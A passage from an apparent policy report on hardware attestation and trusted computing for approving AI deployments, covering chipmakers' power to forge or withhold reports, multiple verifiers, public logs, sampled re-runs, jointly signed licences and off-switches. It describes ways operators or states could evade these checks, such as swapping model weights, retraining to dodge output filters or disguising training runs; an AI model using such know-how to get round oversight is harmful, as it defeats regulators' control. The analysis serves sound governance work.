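Regulators may want much of the power that worries the clinic. Gomes proposes that AI chips regularly report to a licensing authority and lose some of their capability if they miss a report. This works only if someone has the power to withhold approval, which is also needed when a chip turns out to have a serious flaw. A single certificate authority can revoke the affected certificates quickly, but with twenty independent authorities, an operator could look for the one slowest to revoke.

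Having few chip suppliers makes it practical to require attestation. Gomes cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that computing hardware is a good point for regulation partly because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A government that wants every new AI chip to support attestation has to persuade or compel only a handful of companies. If there were hundreds of chipmakers, the government would have to inspect them all, and developers could avoid the rule by buying from the least cooperative one.

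If every new AI chip ran only software that one authority had signed, much as iPhones normally run only apps that Apple has approved, undeclared servers would be less of a problem. A regulator would no longer need to account for the work of every new chip, because an unapproved model wouldn't start on it. Older chips would remain outside the system for years.

Concentration can also save effort and make it clearer who is responsible for a failure. Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor could undergo one thorough audit that all cloud customers rely on, which would be cheaper than each customer repeating the work. If a single company certifies a chip, a regulator knows whom to question when the certificate is wrong.

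A vendor can control approvals without being legally responsible for them. NVIDIA can decide whether a GPU passes, but its terms make the customer "fully responsible for all aspects" of a product built with its attestation and leave the customer with any liability, so the customer bears the loss if the result is wrong. An approver who wants clear responsibility would have to require it by law or negotiate it. Gomes likewise notes that hardware controls don't create institutional accountability and that they depend on the cooperation of very few private companies. This concentration helps a government enforce its rule, but it also makes it easier for those companies to resist.

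### The objection from users' freedom

Critics of trusted hardware argue that companies have long used it against the machines' owners, treating them as attackers. Media companies have used protected areas of processors to stop people from copying films they paid for, and device makers have used locked start-up software to stop owners from installing another operating system. GrapheneOS makes the same accusation, saying that apps are enforcing Google's business interests in the name of security.

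A similar harm could occur in AI. A small company might write its own serving program and satisfy every evaluator, but the program would still fail if the vendor's list accepts only the vendor's software. The vendor might have a good reason for this restriction, such as the cost of testing other companies' code, but it would protect the vendor's sales as effectively as a ban intended to do so. A government could also misuse the list by first excluding dangerous models and later excluding models that criticize the government.

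The objection is weaker when the user sets the condition. When the clinic requires attestation to protect its patients' notes, the hardware again restricts the machine's owner, but that owner is a large cloud company, and the clinic, as the user, benefits. The clinic can also edit its list of accepted software if it changes its mind, which the owner of a locked phone can't do.

GrapheneOS's position supports this distinction. It recommends hardware attestation to app developers as a stronger check than Google's service, even though a vendor's list shuts out its users. It objects to who decides which systems are acceptable. The equivalent for AI approvals would be to rely on the chipmaker to confirm that a chip is genuine and let the approver decide which models and serving code are acceptable. The chipmaker could still forge or withhold a report, but it could no longer exclude a competitor's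 software just by leaving it off a list.

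## Ways to spread control, and what each costs

Even if the approver decides which software is acceptable, the chipmaker keeps its powers to forge, withhold and observe. Several remedies reduce these powers, but most give some power to a new party. An approver therefore has to ask which powers a remedy takes from the chipmaker and which it leaves.

### More than one verifier

A second company can check the same evidence as the first, so customers don't have to rely only on the company that runs the machine. In June 2026 DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, announced such a service with Google Cloud. DigiCert verifies protected machines that Google hosts, and Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes its verdict as complementing Google's own attestation.

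They still have to rely on the company that made the chip. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* describes an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. DigiCert, where Trzupek is a senior vice president, acts as the verifier. The scanner's maker and the model's developer remain the endorsers and supply the reference values. If the maker certified a fake scanner or listed faulty firmware as good, the scanner would still pass DigiCert's checks.

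The approver also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Requiring a pass from both Google and DigiCert lets either company block a good server, while accepting a pass from either lets one company admit a bad server on its own. A third verifier and a 2-of-3 rule would avoid both problems, but three companies would then see the clinic's requests.

In its slides, DigiCert also offers to sign the model, manage the TEE that runs it and revoke its keys if a check fails. A clinic that bought all of these services would move several powers to DigiCert, so to spread control it should buy only the verification.

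SecretVM, a service from SCRT Labs that runs protected virtual machines, offers a different way for several parties to check a machine. According to Secret Network Foundation (2026), a SecretVM can return several attestation tokens at once, each issued under a different policy. The operator, an auditor and the customer can each have their own account and policy, so none of them has to accept another's definition of a healthy machine.

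However, Intel signs every token and makes the processor that produces the evidence, so it can forge or withhold all the tokens together. Secret Network Foundation calls Intel an independent third party with no operational stake in the workload, and Intel is independent of the host. By default, the only policy is one that SCRT Labs wrote. The operator enters the account keys for any extra policies, so a customer should check that the token for its own policy is present.

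### Chips from rival makers

An approver who wants to depend less on Intel needs a result that doesn't pass through Intel. SecretVM also runs on AMD processors, though Raykker of SCRT Labs describes Intel as the intended choice and AMD as a second processor family added later.

A second chipmaker can expose a false report from the first only if both attest to the same thing. The clinic's server already needs signatures from both Intel and NVIDIA, but Intel's covers the software and weights that the virtual machine loaded, while NVIDIA's covers the GPU. NVIDIA's signature therefore can't expose a false hash in Intel's report. Requiring both signatures covers more of the machine and gives each company a veto. By contrast, if the auditor runs test 90bd on an Intel machine and again on an AMD machine, the AMD result can expose a forged Intel result.

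The serving report has no such cross-check, because a second server can report only what it has loaded itself.

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has built a system that divides a secret among rival makers' hardware. Users who lose their phones need a way to recover the key to their stored data without giving Signal that key. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe a design that uses Intel's TEE at Microsoft, AMD's at Google, and Amazon's own Nitro at Amazon. Recovery works as follows:

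1. The user's new phone proves which account it belongs to, usually with a text-message code, and checks an attestation from each of the three groups of servers.
2. The user enters a PIN, and the phone sends a disguised form of it to all three groups.
3. Each group returns its part of the answer without learning whether the PIN was right.
4. The phone combines the parts. If the PIN was right, the result is the secret key.
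5. Each group counts the attempts and deletes its part after a fixed number.

An attacker who has broken two of the makers' TEEs, and the clouds that host them, still can't reconstruct the key. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that researchers have since defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections by physical means, so the same kind of attack can work on rival chips. An attacker who used it inside both Microsoft's and Google's data centres would still have to break Amazon's protection.

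The drawback is lower availability. Recovery needs all three groups, so any one maker or cloud can stop it. Signal states in its code documentation that it would rather discard every secret than leak one. Users who still have their phones also have a copy of the key, so an outage mainly harms those who lose a phone before Signal has repaired the system. If Signal required only two groups, recovery would survive one outage, but an attacker could steal the key by breaking two TEEs.

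The financial cost is small. Connell and colleagues put the cost of the servers at $0.0025 per user per year, or $1.25 million for 500 million users. Recovery takes about a third of a second. As of July 2024, Signal had deployed part of the system to millions of users and was still deploying the rest.

A model developer could split the key to its weights among three key services in the same way, so that no single maker or cloud could leak it from storage. With Signal, though, the user's own phone reassembles the key. Here the clinic's rented server would do so, and anyone who broke that server's chip would get the whole key.

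Signal also remains a single point of control, because it writes the software for all three groups and for the phones that check them. It considered dividing the system among several organizations but decided that finding trustworthy ones was too difficult and expensive. As a safeguard, it publishes the code and doesn't let a new version of the server software take secrets from an old one. Instead, the phone has to store the secret again, which it can refuse to do.

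### Open chip designs

Open designs let outsiders see how a chip works, which they can't do with any of the rival chips. OpenTitan is a public design for a security chip. Caliptra, from an industry group called the CHIPS Alliance, is a public design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger data-centre chips. Reviewers can search both designs for backdoors and mistakes. Several companies can also build the same design, which reduces dependence on one supplier but puts any flaw in the design into all their chips.

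Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want a similarly open component for FlexHEG, a proposal to put a *guarantee processor* beside or inside an AI chip. The processor would check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules and stop it if necessary. A physical enclosure would protect both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the open processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, while analysing whether existing network cards could do the job would take two to four.

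A published chip design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The clinic's reviewer can check the serving program by rebuilding it and comparing its hash with c41e, but she can't check a chip this way. A factory could alter the circuit, or someone could divert AI chips before the guarantee processor is added. Petrie and Aarne think diversion would be harder if the processor were part of the main chip, because the factory would then print both from the same pattern. This would also make outside audits harder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an earlier memo, leaves factory inspection and the tracing of components between factories out of scope.

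An open design makes a backdoor in the plans harder to hide. But the manufacturer still installs or certifies the key in each chip, so it can certify a fake device or revoke a real one.

### Public logs

A public log can make misuse of a certifying key easier to discover. The log keeps every entry in order, and readers can detect any removal or change. If verifiers rejected any chip whose certificate was missing from the log, Intel could still certify a fake processor, but it would have to publish the certificate for verifiers to accept it. An investigator could then compare the log with factory records and find the extra certificate.

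As with Meta's software log, the discovery might come months after approval. A log also doesn't check whether statements are true, so someone who knows what to look for has to watch it. The company that runs the log could show different copies to different readers, so the watchers need to compare copies.

In DigiCert's demonstration, the machine's evidence goes into Rekor, a public log, before the key service releases the model's key. That order is worth copying because it prevents a machine from getting the key without leaving a record. But each entry shows the public when someone checked a machine, which could give competitors some information that only the verifier had before.

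Withholding is harder to log, because a refusal produces no certificate. An approver could require verifiers to log each request and its outcome, so that a developer could prove it had asked and received no answer. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature easily proves someone approved an update, but proving that they never signed another would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds their key.

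### Evidence from outside the chip

Someone can use logs to catch a false report only if they have other evidence to compare it with. The model's replies are one source of such evidence. The clinic could save its prompts and the replies, and an inspector could later re-run a random sample of the prompts using weights 7f3a on another maker's hardware. If the server had used 2b08, some of the new replies should differ from the saved ones, regardless of what the chip reported.

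If one reply in 100 came from the wrong model, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

`1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95`

To be likely to catch a provider that uses the wrong model for one reply in 1,000, the inspector would need to check a sample of about 3,000 replies. Out of a million replies, that repeats 0.3 percent of the work, which takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of every reply. The clinic has to choose the sample after it receives the replies, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could use the right model for just those prompts.

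An inspector may not recognize a wrong reply even when the sample contains one. As Sokolov's caveats suggest, honest runs can differ too, so the inspector needs the original random settings and a rule for how much difference to tolerate. A compressed copy of the right model may also give many identical answers, which would require a larger sample. The inspector also needs access to the weights and the patient notes. A TEE from another maker could protect both, but using it means trusting that maker with them.

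Records of power and network use can reveal when a developer lies about how it uses its data centre. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer claims to use 80 percent of its data centre for serving models and 20 percent for training, but uses all of it to train one model. Large training runs need many closely connected machines, so a cloud operator could notice the connections. Power use can also give a rough estimate of the computing done. But a developer could describe parts of one long training run as several unrelated runs, and power records would not reveal this. They also can't distinguish model 7f3a from model 2b08, since models of the same size use about the same power. A developer that owns its data centre could falsify its records, so a regulator would want them from the electricity company or from the regulator's own equipment.

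Physical inspection addresses the risk posed by whoever holds the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer in the field, argues that cloud attestation is insufficient because a TEE's security depends on where it runs. After a talk on the subject in November 2024, a working group that included people from Google began pushing for better attestation, but its work gradually stopped.

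Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take two to ten person-years, and they hope for usable results within one to three years. They also note reports that some seals used in nuclear agreements have been compromised. Inspectors can find signs that someone opened a server, but they probably won't find a circuit that was altered at the factory before the seal went on. They also gain the power to withhold verification by delaying a visit or refusing to sign.

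### Joint control of rules and updates

Whoever writes the rules for FlexHEG's guarantee processor would have more power than an ordinary verifier, because the processor could stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor accept new firmware, which contains the rules, only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The device keeps a list of the parties' public keys, checks each signature against the hash of the new firmware, and counts each party only once.

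Different changes could require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within a fixed range. An update that changes who may sign later updates should require the most signatures, since a narrow majority could otherwise use one to remove the minority permanently.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works out how a group of major states might share this power. It uses a different threshold for each kind of decision:

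| Decision | Signatures needed | What no state can do alone | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | All approvers | Impose a rule on the others | Any approver can block a rule that the rest consider urgent |
| Extend the current rules | For example, a majority | Stop everyone's chips by refusing | A majority can secretly keep old rules in force |
| License a particular user's chips | Any one of several major states | Shut down that user's chips | One lenient state can license a user that the others distrust |

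The extension is meant to prevent deadlock. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without current rules shuts down. If every renewal needed unanimous approval, one approver could demand concessions from the others by withholding approval as the deadline approached. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would gain even more by refusing, because everyone else's chips would stop.

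A majority rule reduces this danger but creates another. Suppose three blocs have approved stricter rules after a warning about a new risk. Two of them could also sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. Chips could attest which rules they run, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit. The paper also suggests keeping each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, and leaves the details to future research.

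Two of the three blocs could also jointly refuse an extension and make demands of the third. According to the paper, some might welcome this as leverage for stricter safety rules or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

A simple vote on new rules would avoid the unanimous veto, but the paper expects major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs k of n votes to pass, the paper puts that number at n − k, which is one too few. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a state with one vote can't block a change because the other four votes are enough to pass it, so it would need two.

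Another way to limit the damage from a deadlock is a *baseline ruleset*, restrictions that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might always permit small groups of chips to run anything, or permit larger groups to run models that an authority has confirmed to be safe. A dispute among governments then couldn't turn off the clinic's approved model. The baseline would be technically difficult to build in early versions, and if it couldn't be revoked, nobody could repair a fault in it without the owners' cooperation.

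Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a major effort by outsiders to develop a working version. Their rough guess is that adding 1 to 2 percent to hardware costs would be acceptable in typical cases, or 5 percent if regulations required it. They expect that adding the processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that replacing older chips in frontier development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the change would be complete between early 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also considered parts that operators could add to existing machines.

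### Jointly signed compute licences

Rules apply to many chips at once, while a licence can permit a particular model to run for a limited time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits that stop it from working without a recent licence. Each circuit sends out a nonce, an authorizer signs a licence for that nonce, and the circuit adds to its remaining allowance if the signature is valid. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. After a power cut, a data centre could not restart until the authorizer signed again, so a sole authorizer could keep it shut down by refusing to sign.

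Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it gets a licence. The licence names the model and sets a computing budget, a period and a policy. For each period, verified people contribute a special currency for or against running the agent. To favour broad support over wealth, the system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

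`support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ...)²`

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36, more than all the supporters together. Each side's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The supporters therefore get (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the opponent gets 6² = 36, so the supporters win by 64.

The agent runs only if support also reaches a minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin, which can be larger for starting an agent than for continuing one. If the margins were 50 and 20, for instance, this agent could start. If a second opponent then contributed 4, opposition would rise to (6 + 2)² = 64 and the lead would fall to 36, enough to continue the agent but not to start it. Outside safety evaluations cap the computing budget and can forbid the agent altogether, regardless of the vote, so whoever certifies the cap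 still has a veto.

The formula depends on each person voting only once. If the opponent had posed as four people contributing 9 units each, opposition would have been (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144, enough to win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies each person. They leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it, and they exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Their proposal suits an agent with a definable community of voters, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, better than it suits a general chatbot, which has no such community. They prove some properties of the voting rules, but nobody has yet reported a trial with real voters or chips.

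The chip accepts a licence signed with the right key, regardless of how people voted. Chandra and colleagues recognize that whoever holds this key has the real authority, and they suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. Of these options, only dividing the key prevents one party from signing a licence that voters rejected or withholding one they approved.

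A *threshold signature* is one way to divide the key. Each representative holds a share, and any k of them can together produce one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the whole key. This would suit a chip that can check only one signature, and representatives can usually be replaced without changing the chip. Unlike FlexHEG's separate signatures, however, a threshold signature may not show who took part, which matters if someone later has to answer for a bad approval.

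### Appeals when approval fails

A developer that wrongly loses its licence needs someone who can correct the decision. Chandra and colleagues let the parties challenge a finding that an agent caused harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. They also recommend that an agent be stopped by pausing it for a review, with due process. But their licences expire automatically, so if a licence lasts 30 days and an appeal takes 45, a developer refused renewal has to shut down before the appeal ends, even if it eventually wins.

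The approver could close this gap with a short temporary licence, signed by a separate appeals panel or by a few of the usual signatories. A valid report showing the wrong weights should rule out the licence, just as it rules out an emergency override. The temporary licence reduces everyone else's power to block a good deployment, but gives its signers a limited power to admit a bad one.

The panel also has to be able to act on evidence other than the disputed report. For example, it can't make NVIDIA restore a revoked certificate, but the approval rule could let it accept sampled re-runs and a physical inspection for a few weeks while the clinic finds another server. If the chip can't run without the vendor's signature, as with an embedded off-switch, the panel's decision has no effect unless the panel holds a share of the signing key.

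Some deployments can't be stopped safely while an appeal is pending. For the MRI scanner, Trzupek recommends checking at start-up, when releasing keys and between procedures, with a safe fallback if a check fails. An abrupt shutdown with a patient in the scanner could do more harm than finishing the scan.

### Matching the remedies to the powers

No single remedy reduces every power, so the approver needs a separate combination for each:

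| Power to reduce | Combination | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a test result | Repeat the test on rival makers' chips and require two of three | Faults in the test, or a weakness that the makers share | More computing, with the weights exposed to more TEEs |
| Forging a serving report | Several verifiers, logged certificates, sampled re-runs and inspections | The chipmaker can still deceive the approver for a time | Staff, and another party's access to prompts and weights |
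| Withholding | A spare server with other makers' chips, several verifiers and temporary licences | The cloud operator can switch off every server it runs | Idle hardware, and a bad deployment may run a little longer |
| Defining | Jointly signed rules and software lists, published in a log | The chipmaker still writes its own firmware | Slower updates and possible deadlock |
| Observing | The approver's own verifier, using downloaded reference values and certificate lists | The vendor may see the downloads | Maintenance, and a risk of outdated lists |

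The clinic and its regulator could use existing equipment for a second verifier, a log, a small sample of re-runs and a temporary licence enforced by the key service. FlexHEG and embedded off-switches need new hardware. They also add a power to stop machines, which the approver then has to divide among several parties.

These remedies do least to reduce the power to forge a serving report. When the clinic's server first requests the key to the weights, there are no replies to sample, and every verifier is checking a signature from the same chipmaker. An inspector may already have examined the server, but a seal can't expose a false certificate. The approver can catch a forgery earlier by scheduling the first re-runs soon after launch, perhaps on invented notes before the clinic sends any real ones.

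## How much weight attestation can carry in company, regulatory and treaty approval

How long an approver can tolerate an undetected forgery depends on who would forge the report and what they could do before the first re-run. A company checking its own release mostly has to worry about mistakes, intruders and the odd dishonest employee. A state checking a rival has to assume that the other side controls the building, the guards and perhaps the chip factory. The same valid report should therefore count for more in some decisions than in others:

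| Setting | Who holds the machines | Who might cheat | Possible attestors | Role of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own release | The developer or its cloud operator | An employee or an intruder | The developer's security staff, an invited evaluator | A condition inside the company, but only information for outsiders |
| A customer hosting a developer's model | The customer or its cloud operator | The customer, by copying or altering the model, or the developer, through software that leaks data | A verifier that both sides accept | A condition for both sides |
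| A domestic regulator or auditor | The developer or its cloud operator | The developer | Independent evaluators, a verifier that the regulator appoints | A condition for linking the tested model to the served one |
| An agreement between states | A state, or companies under its influence | The state itself | Joint inspectors, verifiers from several countries | One piece of evidence, counted beside inspections |

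### Two ratings of similar hardware

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examines 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, rates each by how close it is to practical use:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection |
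| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Remote attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | TEE attestation of AI work to the standard that governance needs |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

Attestation appears twice because commercial products already offer it, but not at the strength Ansari thinks governance needs. One reason for the lower rating is that the GPU protections in the sources Ansari reviewed didn't cover work spread over several GPUs. That objection is now weaker for models in service, because NVIDIA has published results for a model with 397 billion weights on a protected server, but it still applies to training runs on thousands of chips. The other reason is that these protections, which chipmakers designed for cloud customers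 who share machines, don't defend a GPU against physical attack by its owner.

The phrase "without a working prototype" also seems too harsh for smaller tasks, since the Cambridge audit and the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues are both working prototypes for testing or running a single model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 further mechanisms for governing models in service. It rates TEE attestation of a model's answers as near-term, with roughly two to three years of integration work ahead. This rating is better than the one from five months earlier because attesting one model while it answers questions is a smaller job than attesting a whole training run, and because the September scale mainly measures whether commercial building blocks exist, not because of progress in between. Ansari assesses resistance to cheating separately. The paper rates a certificate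 tying each answer to the prompt, weights and TEE as still requiring R&D.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the September ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The second rater did not check any of the April ratings.

The building blocks are also mostly out of users' reach. Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers as it stood on 22 May 2026:

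| Provider | Protected computing for rent | Attestation for users of its model service |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Confidential virtual machines, Confidential Space and an attestation service | Not available through Vertex AI, which serves Gemini |
| Amazon Web Services | Nitro Enclaves | Not available through Bedrock |
| OpenAI | None listed | No documented protected service |
| Anthropic | None listed | No documented protected service |

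A customer can rent a protected machine from Google and attest its own software, but can't get Vertex AI to attest the Gemini model that answers a prompt. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions rather than to missing technology. Cohere's service supports this view because it already lets a business check a deployment before sending it any requests. An approver who wanted the same from the four large providers would probably have to negotiate for it or wait.

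### A developer checking its own release

The two papers disagree about whether attestation suits company self-regulation. In April, Ansari listed TEE attestation among the few tools that do, since a company can adopt it without any law. In September, Ansari rated it "blocked" because a trusted outside party has to check the attestation, and self-regulation can't create one. The right rating depends on who has to believe the result.

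A developer's release manager may want to know that the servers have loaded 7f3a, the version that passed its tests, rather than an experimental version with a similar name. The company's security team can run the verifier itself, and an employee or intruder who swaps the model usually won't also control the verifier. If the check fails, the company should stop the release, because it can investigate the cause without asking anyone's permission.

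A customer or regulator learns much less from the same pass, because the company wrote the policy, chose the verifier and can drop the check when a deadline approaches. Outsiders should treat the result only as information until an independent party holds at least one of those powers. A company can invite an outsider to take part, and some already have, so "blocked" is too strong a word.

### Tests that developers and outsiders have run together

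The clearest examples involve OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets organizations run agreed code on material they don't show each other. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, with Anthropic supplying GPT-2 and the institute supplying five rows of a biology dataset.

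The trial worked as follows:

1. Each side published a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real one.
2. Both sides reviewed the test code and signed it.
3. A TEE on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, produced evidence that NVIDIA's and Microsoft's services checked.
4. Each side sent its asset to the TEE over an encrypted connection, and the TEE ran the test.
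5. The researcher received the result, and the TEE shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Preparing the test and agreeing to run it took the other 96 percent of the time. This suggests that human review will take a large share of the effort in a serious evaluation, though a test with five rows of data gives little indication of the computing time needed. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the TEE was sound, like the padlock in a web browser. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full design, which a developer would want to hide for an unreleased model.

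In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

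*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how PySyft divides power in an evaluation of this kind. One party starts the TEE and pays for it. Both parties can request a signed hash of the TEE's software before they upload anything, and both must approve the code. The starting party's only extra power is to turn the TEE off, so it can withhold a result but can't read the other party's files.

This division is fair if both parties rent the machine from someone else. In the Gemini test, however, Google also owned the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware, and on whoever verified it, to keep Google from reading the prompts. Neither announcement names the verifier. If it was Google's own attestation service, the evaluators were also trusting Google to report honestly on its own cloud.

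Because the evaluators never saw the weights, they couldn't tell from the test alone whether Google had uploaded the model it offers to the public. Nothing suggests that it uploaded a different one, but users would need a matching hash from the serving machine to rule this out. As of May, Vertex AI didn't provide one.

Both announcements come from participants, and neither includes scores, costs or running times. They are good evidence that two organizations can now complete a confidential test with material they care about.

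### A customer hosting a developer's model

Attestation can carry the most weight when a customer runs a developer's model on machines the customer owns or rents. The developer can withhold the key to the model weights, and the customer can withhold its data, until their conditions are met. They don't need a law or a public authority to enforce the arrangement.

The developer also has to consider a customer who retrains the model to remove its safety behaviour. In the September ratings, output filters become inadequate against a moderately capable customer of this kind, who can train the model to avoid triggering them. Attestation does better because retraining changes the hash.

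Ansari rates attestation as adequate against moderately skilled people who retrain a model, but only partly adequate against less skilled ones. It is hard to see why less skilled people should do better against the same protection. The general pattern, that checks on a model's identity withstand retraining better than filters do, is more believable than any single rating.

The developer still has to ask how much a particular customer would gain by attacking the hardware. Ansari argues that protection against commercial opponents only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Their realistic attacks are mostly on software, and signed firmware and secure start-up can stop many of them. A clinic that wants summaries of patient notes has no reason to attack a chip to steal a model it can rent cheaply, but a rival AI company posing as a customer might have a strong one. A developer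 might therefore refuse to send its most valuable weights to some customers even if their machines pass every check.

### A domestic regulator or auditor

Unlike private parties, a regulator can punish a developer for lying. This makes attestation more useful, because a signed report is harder to explain away afterwards than a vague statement. But attestation is also less central for a regulator, because it can order a company to limit, filter or switch off a service.

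In the September ratings, Ansari gives TEE attestation a supporting role under domestic rules and treats seven other measures as the main tools: usage records, customer identification, licensing, output filters, limits on where a model runs, limits on the number of requests, and an off-switch. All seven exist in commercial services today.

According to Ansari, the EU, US and UK approaches to AI regulation all depend on developers' own figures for how much computing they use, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The United States required reports above a higher threshold until January 2025, when a new executive order revoked the one that required them. The UK relies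 on voluntary evaluations.

The September paper adds that the training thresholds place no obligations on inference, the work a model does when it answers users. A deployment approval has to cover inference. These surveys don't settle what evidence an auditor may request under each law or code of practice, so a developer that hopes to meet a legal duty with an attestation report should first check the wording of the relevant law or code.

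Ansari warns legislators against writing rules that assume immature mechanisms already work, because nobody could enforce such rules and the regulator would lose credibility. A rule requiring hardware proof of every training run's size would be one example. A narrower, more realistic rule would require a provider that claims to serve the model an auditor tested to attest the weights on its serving machines. The parts for this are commercially available. Going by Ansari's estimate, a regulator might give the large providers two or three years to connect these parts to their model services.

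Under such a rule, matching hashes would be a condition of approval. The regulator would also need a way to find machines that send no report. Cloud companies already keep billing and network records that could help. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers against a customer who disguises the work, so the regulator should use their results to decide where to look, not as proof.

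Public bodies are still developing the standards that auditors would use. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the test data, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme, run by a ministry and two security bodies, into threats such as theft of weights and tampering with a system's behaviour. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes independent evaluation and auditing as only "beginning to emerge". A regulator that wrote detailed technical rules now might have to rewrite them when these efforts produce common formats.

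### An agreement between states

States have the most to gain from reliable reports. O'Gara and colleagues describe the problem as a security dilemma. If each side suspects the other of breaking the rules, each has a reason to break them first, even if both would prefer to comply. Evidence trusted by both sides would reduce that pressure.

It is much harder to produce, however. Ansari argues that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, and names six as the core of a treaty's verification system:

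| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting a chip's operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by a FlexHEG guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Control of chipmaking equipment and factories | Deployable in part, otherwise near-term |

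The mismatch is only partial. Ansari also considers chip registers and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and states could start with these because neither needs a new kind of processor.

Time may be short for the other four. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the new hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. A fast programme would finish in time in both scenarios, though only just in the pessimistic one, while a slow programme would finish in time only in the optimistic one. The dates are scenarios, not forecasts with a known margin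 of error, and Petrie and Aarne's estimates for replacing older chips were slightly shorter. Still, neither set of figures leaves room for several years of negotiation before the engineering starts.

Ordinary TEE attestation isn't among the six core mechanisms, but in September Ansari called it a main tool for agreements between states. States can jointly set up an authority to check attestation reports and agree to recognize its results, which no single regulator can do. The same paper rates how well each of 20 mechanisms protects against a state that runs the model itself. It rates 17 as inadequate and the other three, including attestation, as offering partial protection. Attestation's rating assumes that providers make it available.

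Ansari treats attestation's usefulness to an institution and its resistance to cheating as separate questions. A treaty needs both. An international authority can check signatures perfectly and still accept a false report from a chip that a state has altered, or from a chipmaker under government orders. Approval should therefore rest on several pieces of evidence, never on a passed attestation check alone.

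Hardware can still contribute even if it can be defeated. Ansari expects that a state with specialist laboratories could alter individual chips, but considers altering thousands implausible. The aim should be to make tampering leave traces that an inspector can find, as nuclear safeguards do. As with sampled replies, checking 300 random chips would probably expose a state that had altered 1 percent of its chips, if an examination always revealed the change. Sampling helps much less if someone added a weakness at the factory, because every chip would have it and none would look unusual. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, so inspectors would also need access to designs and factories.

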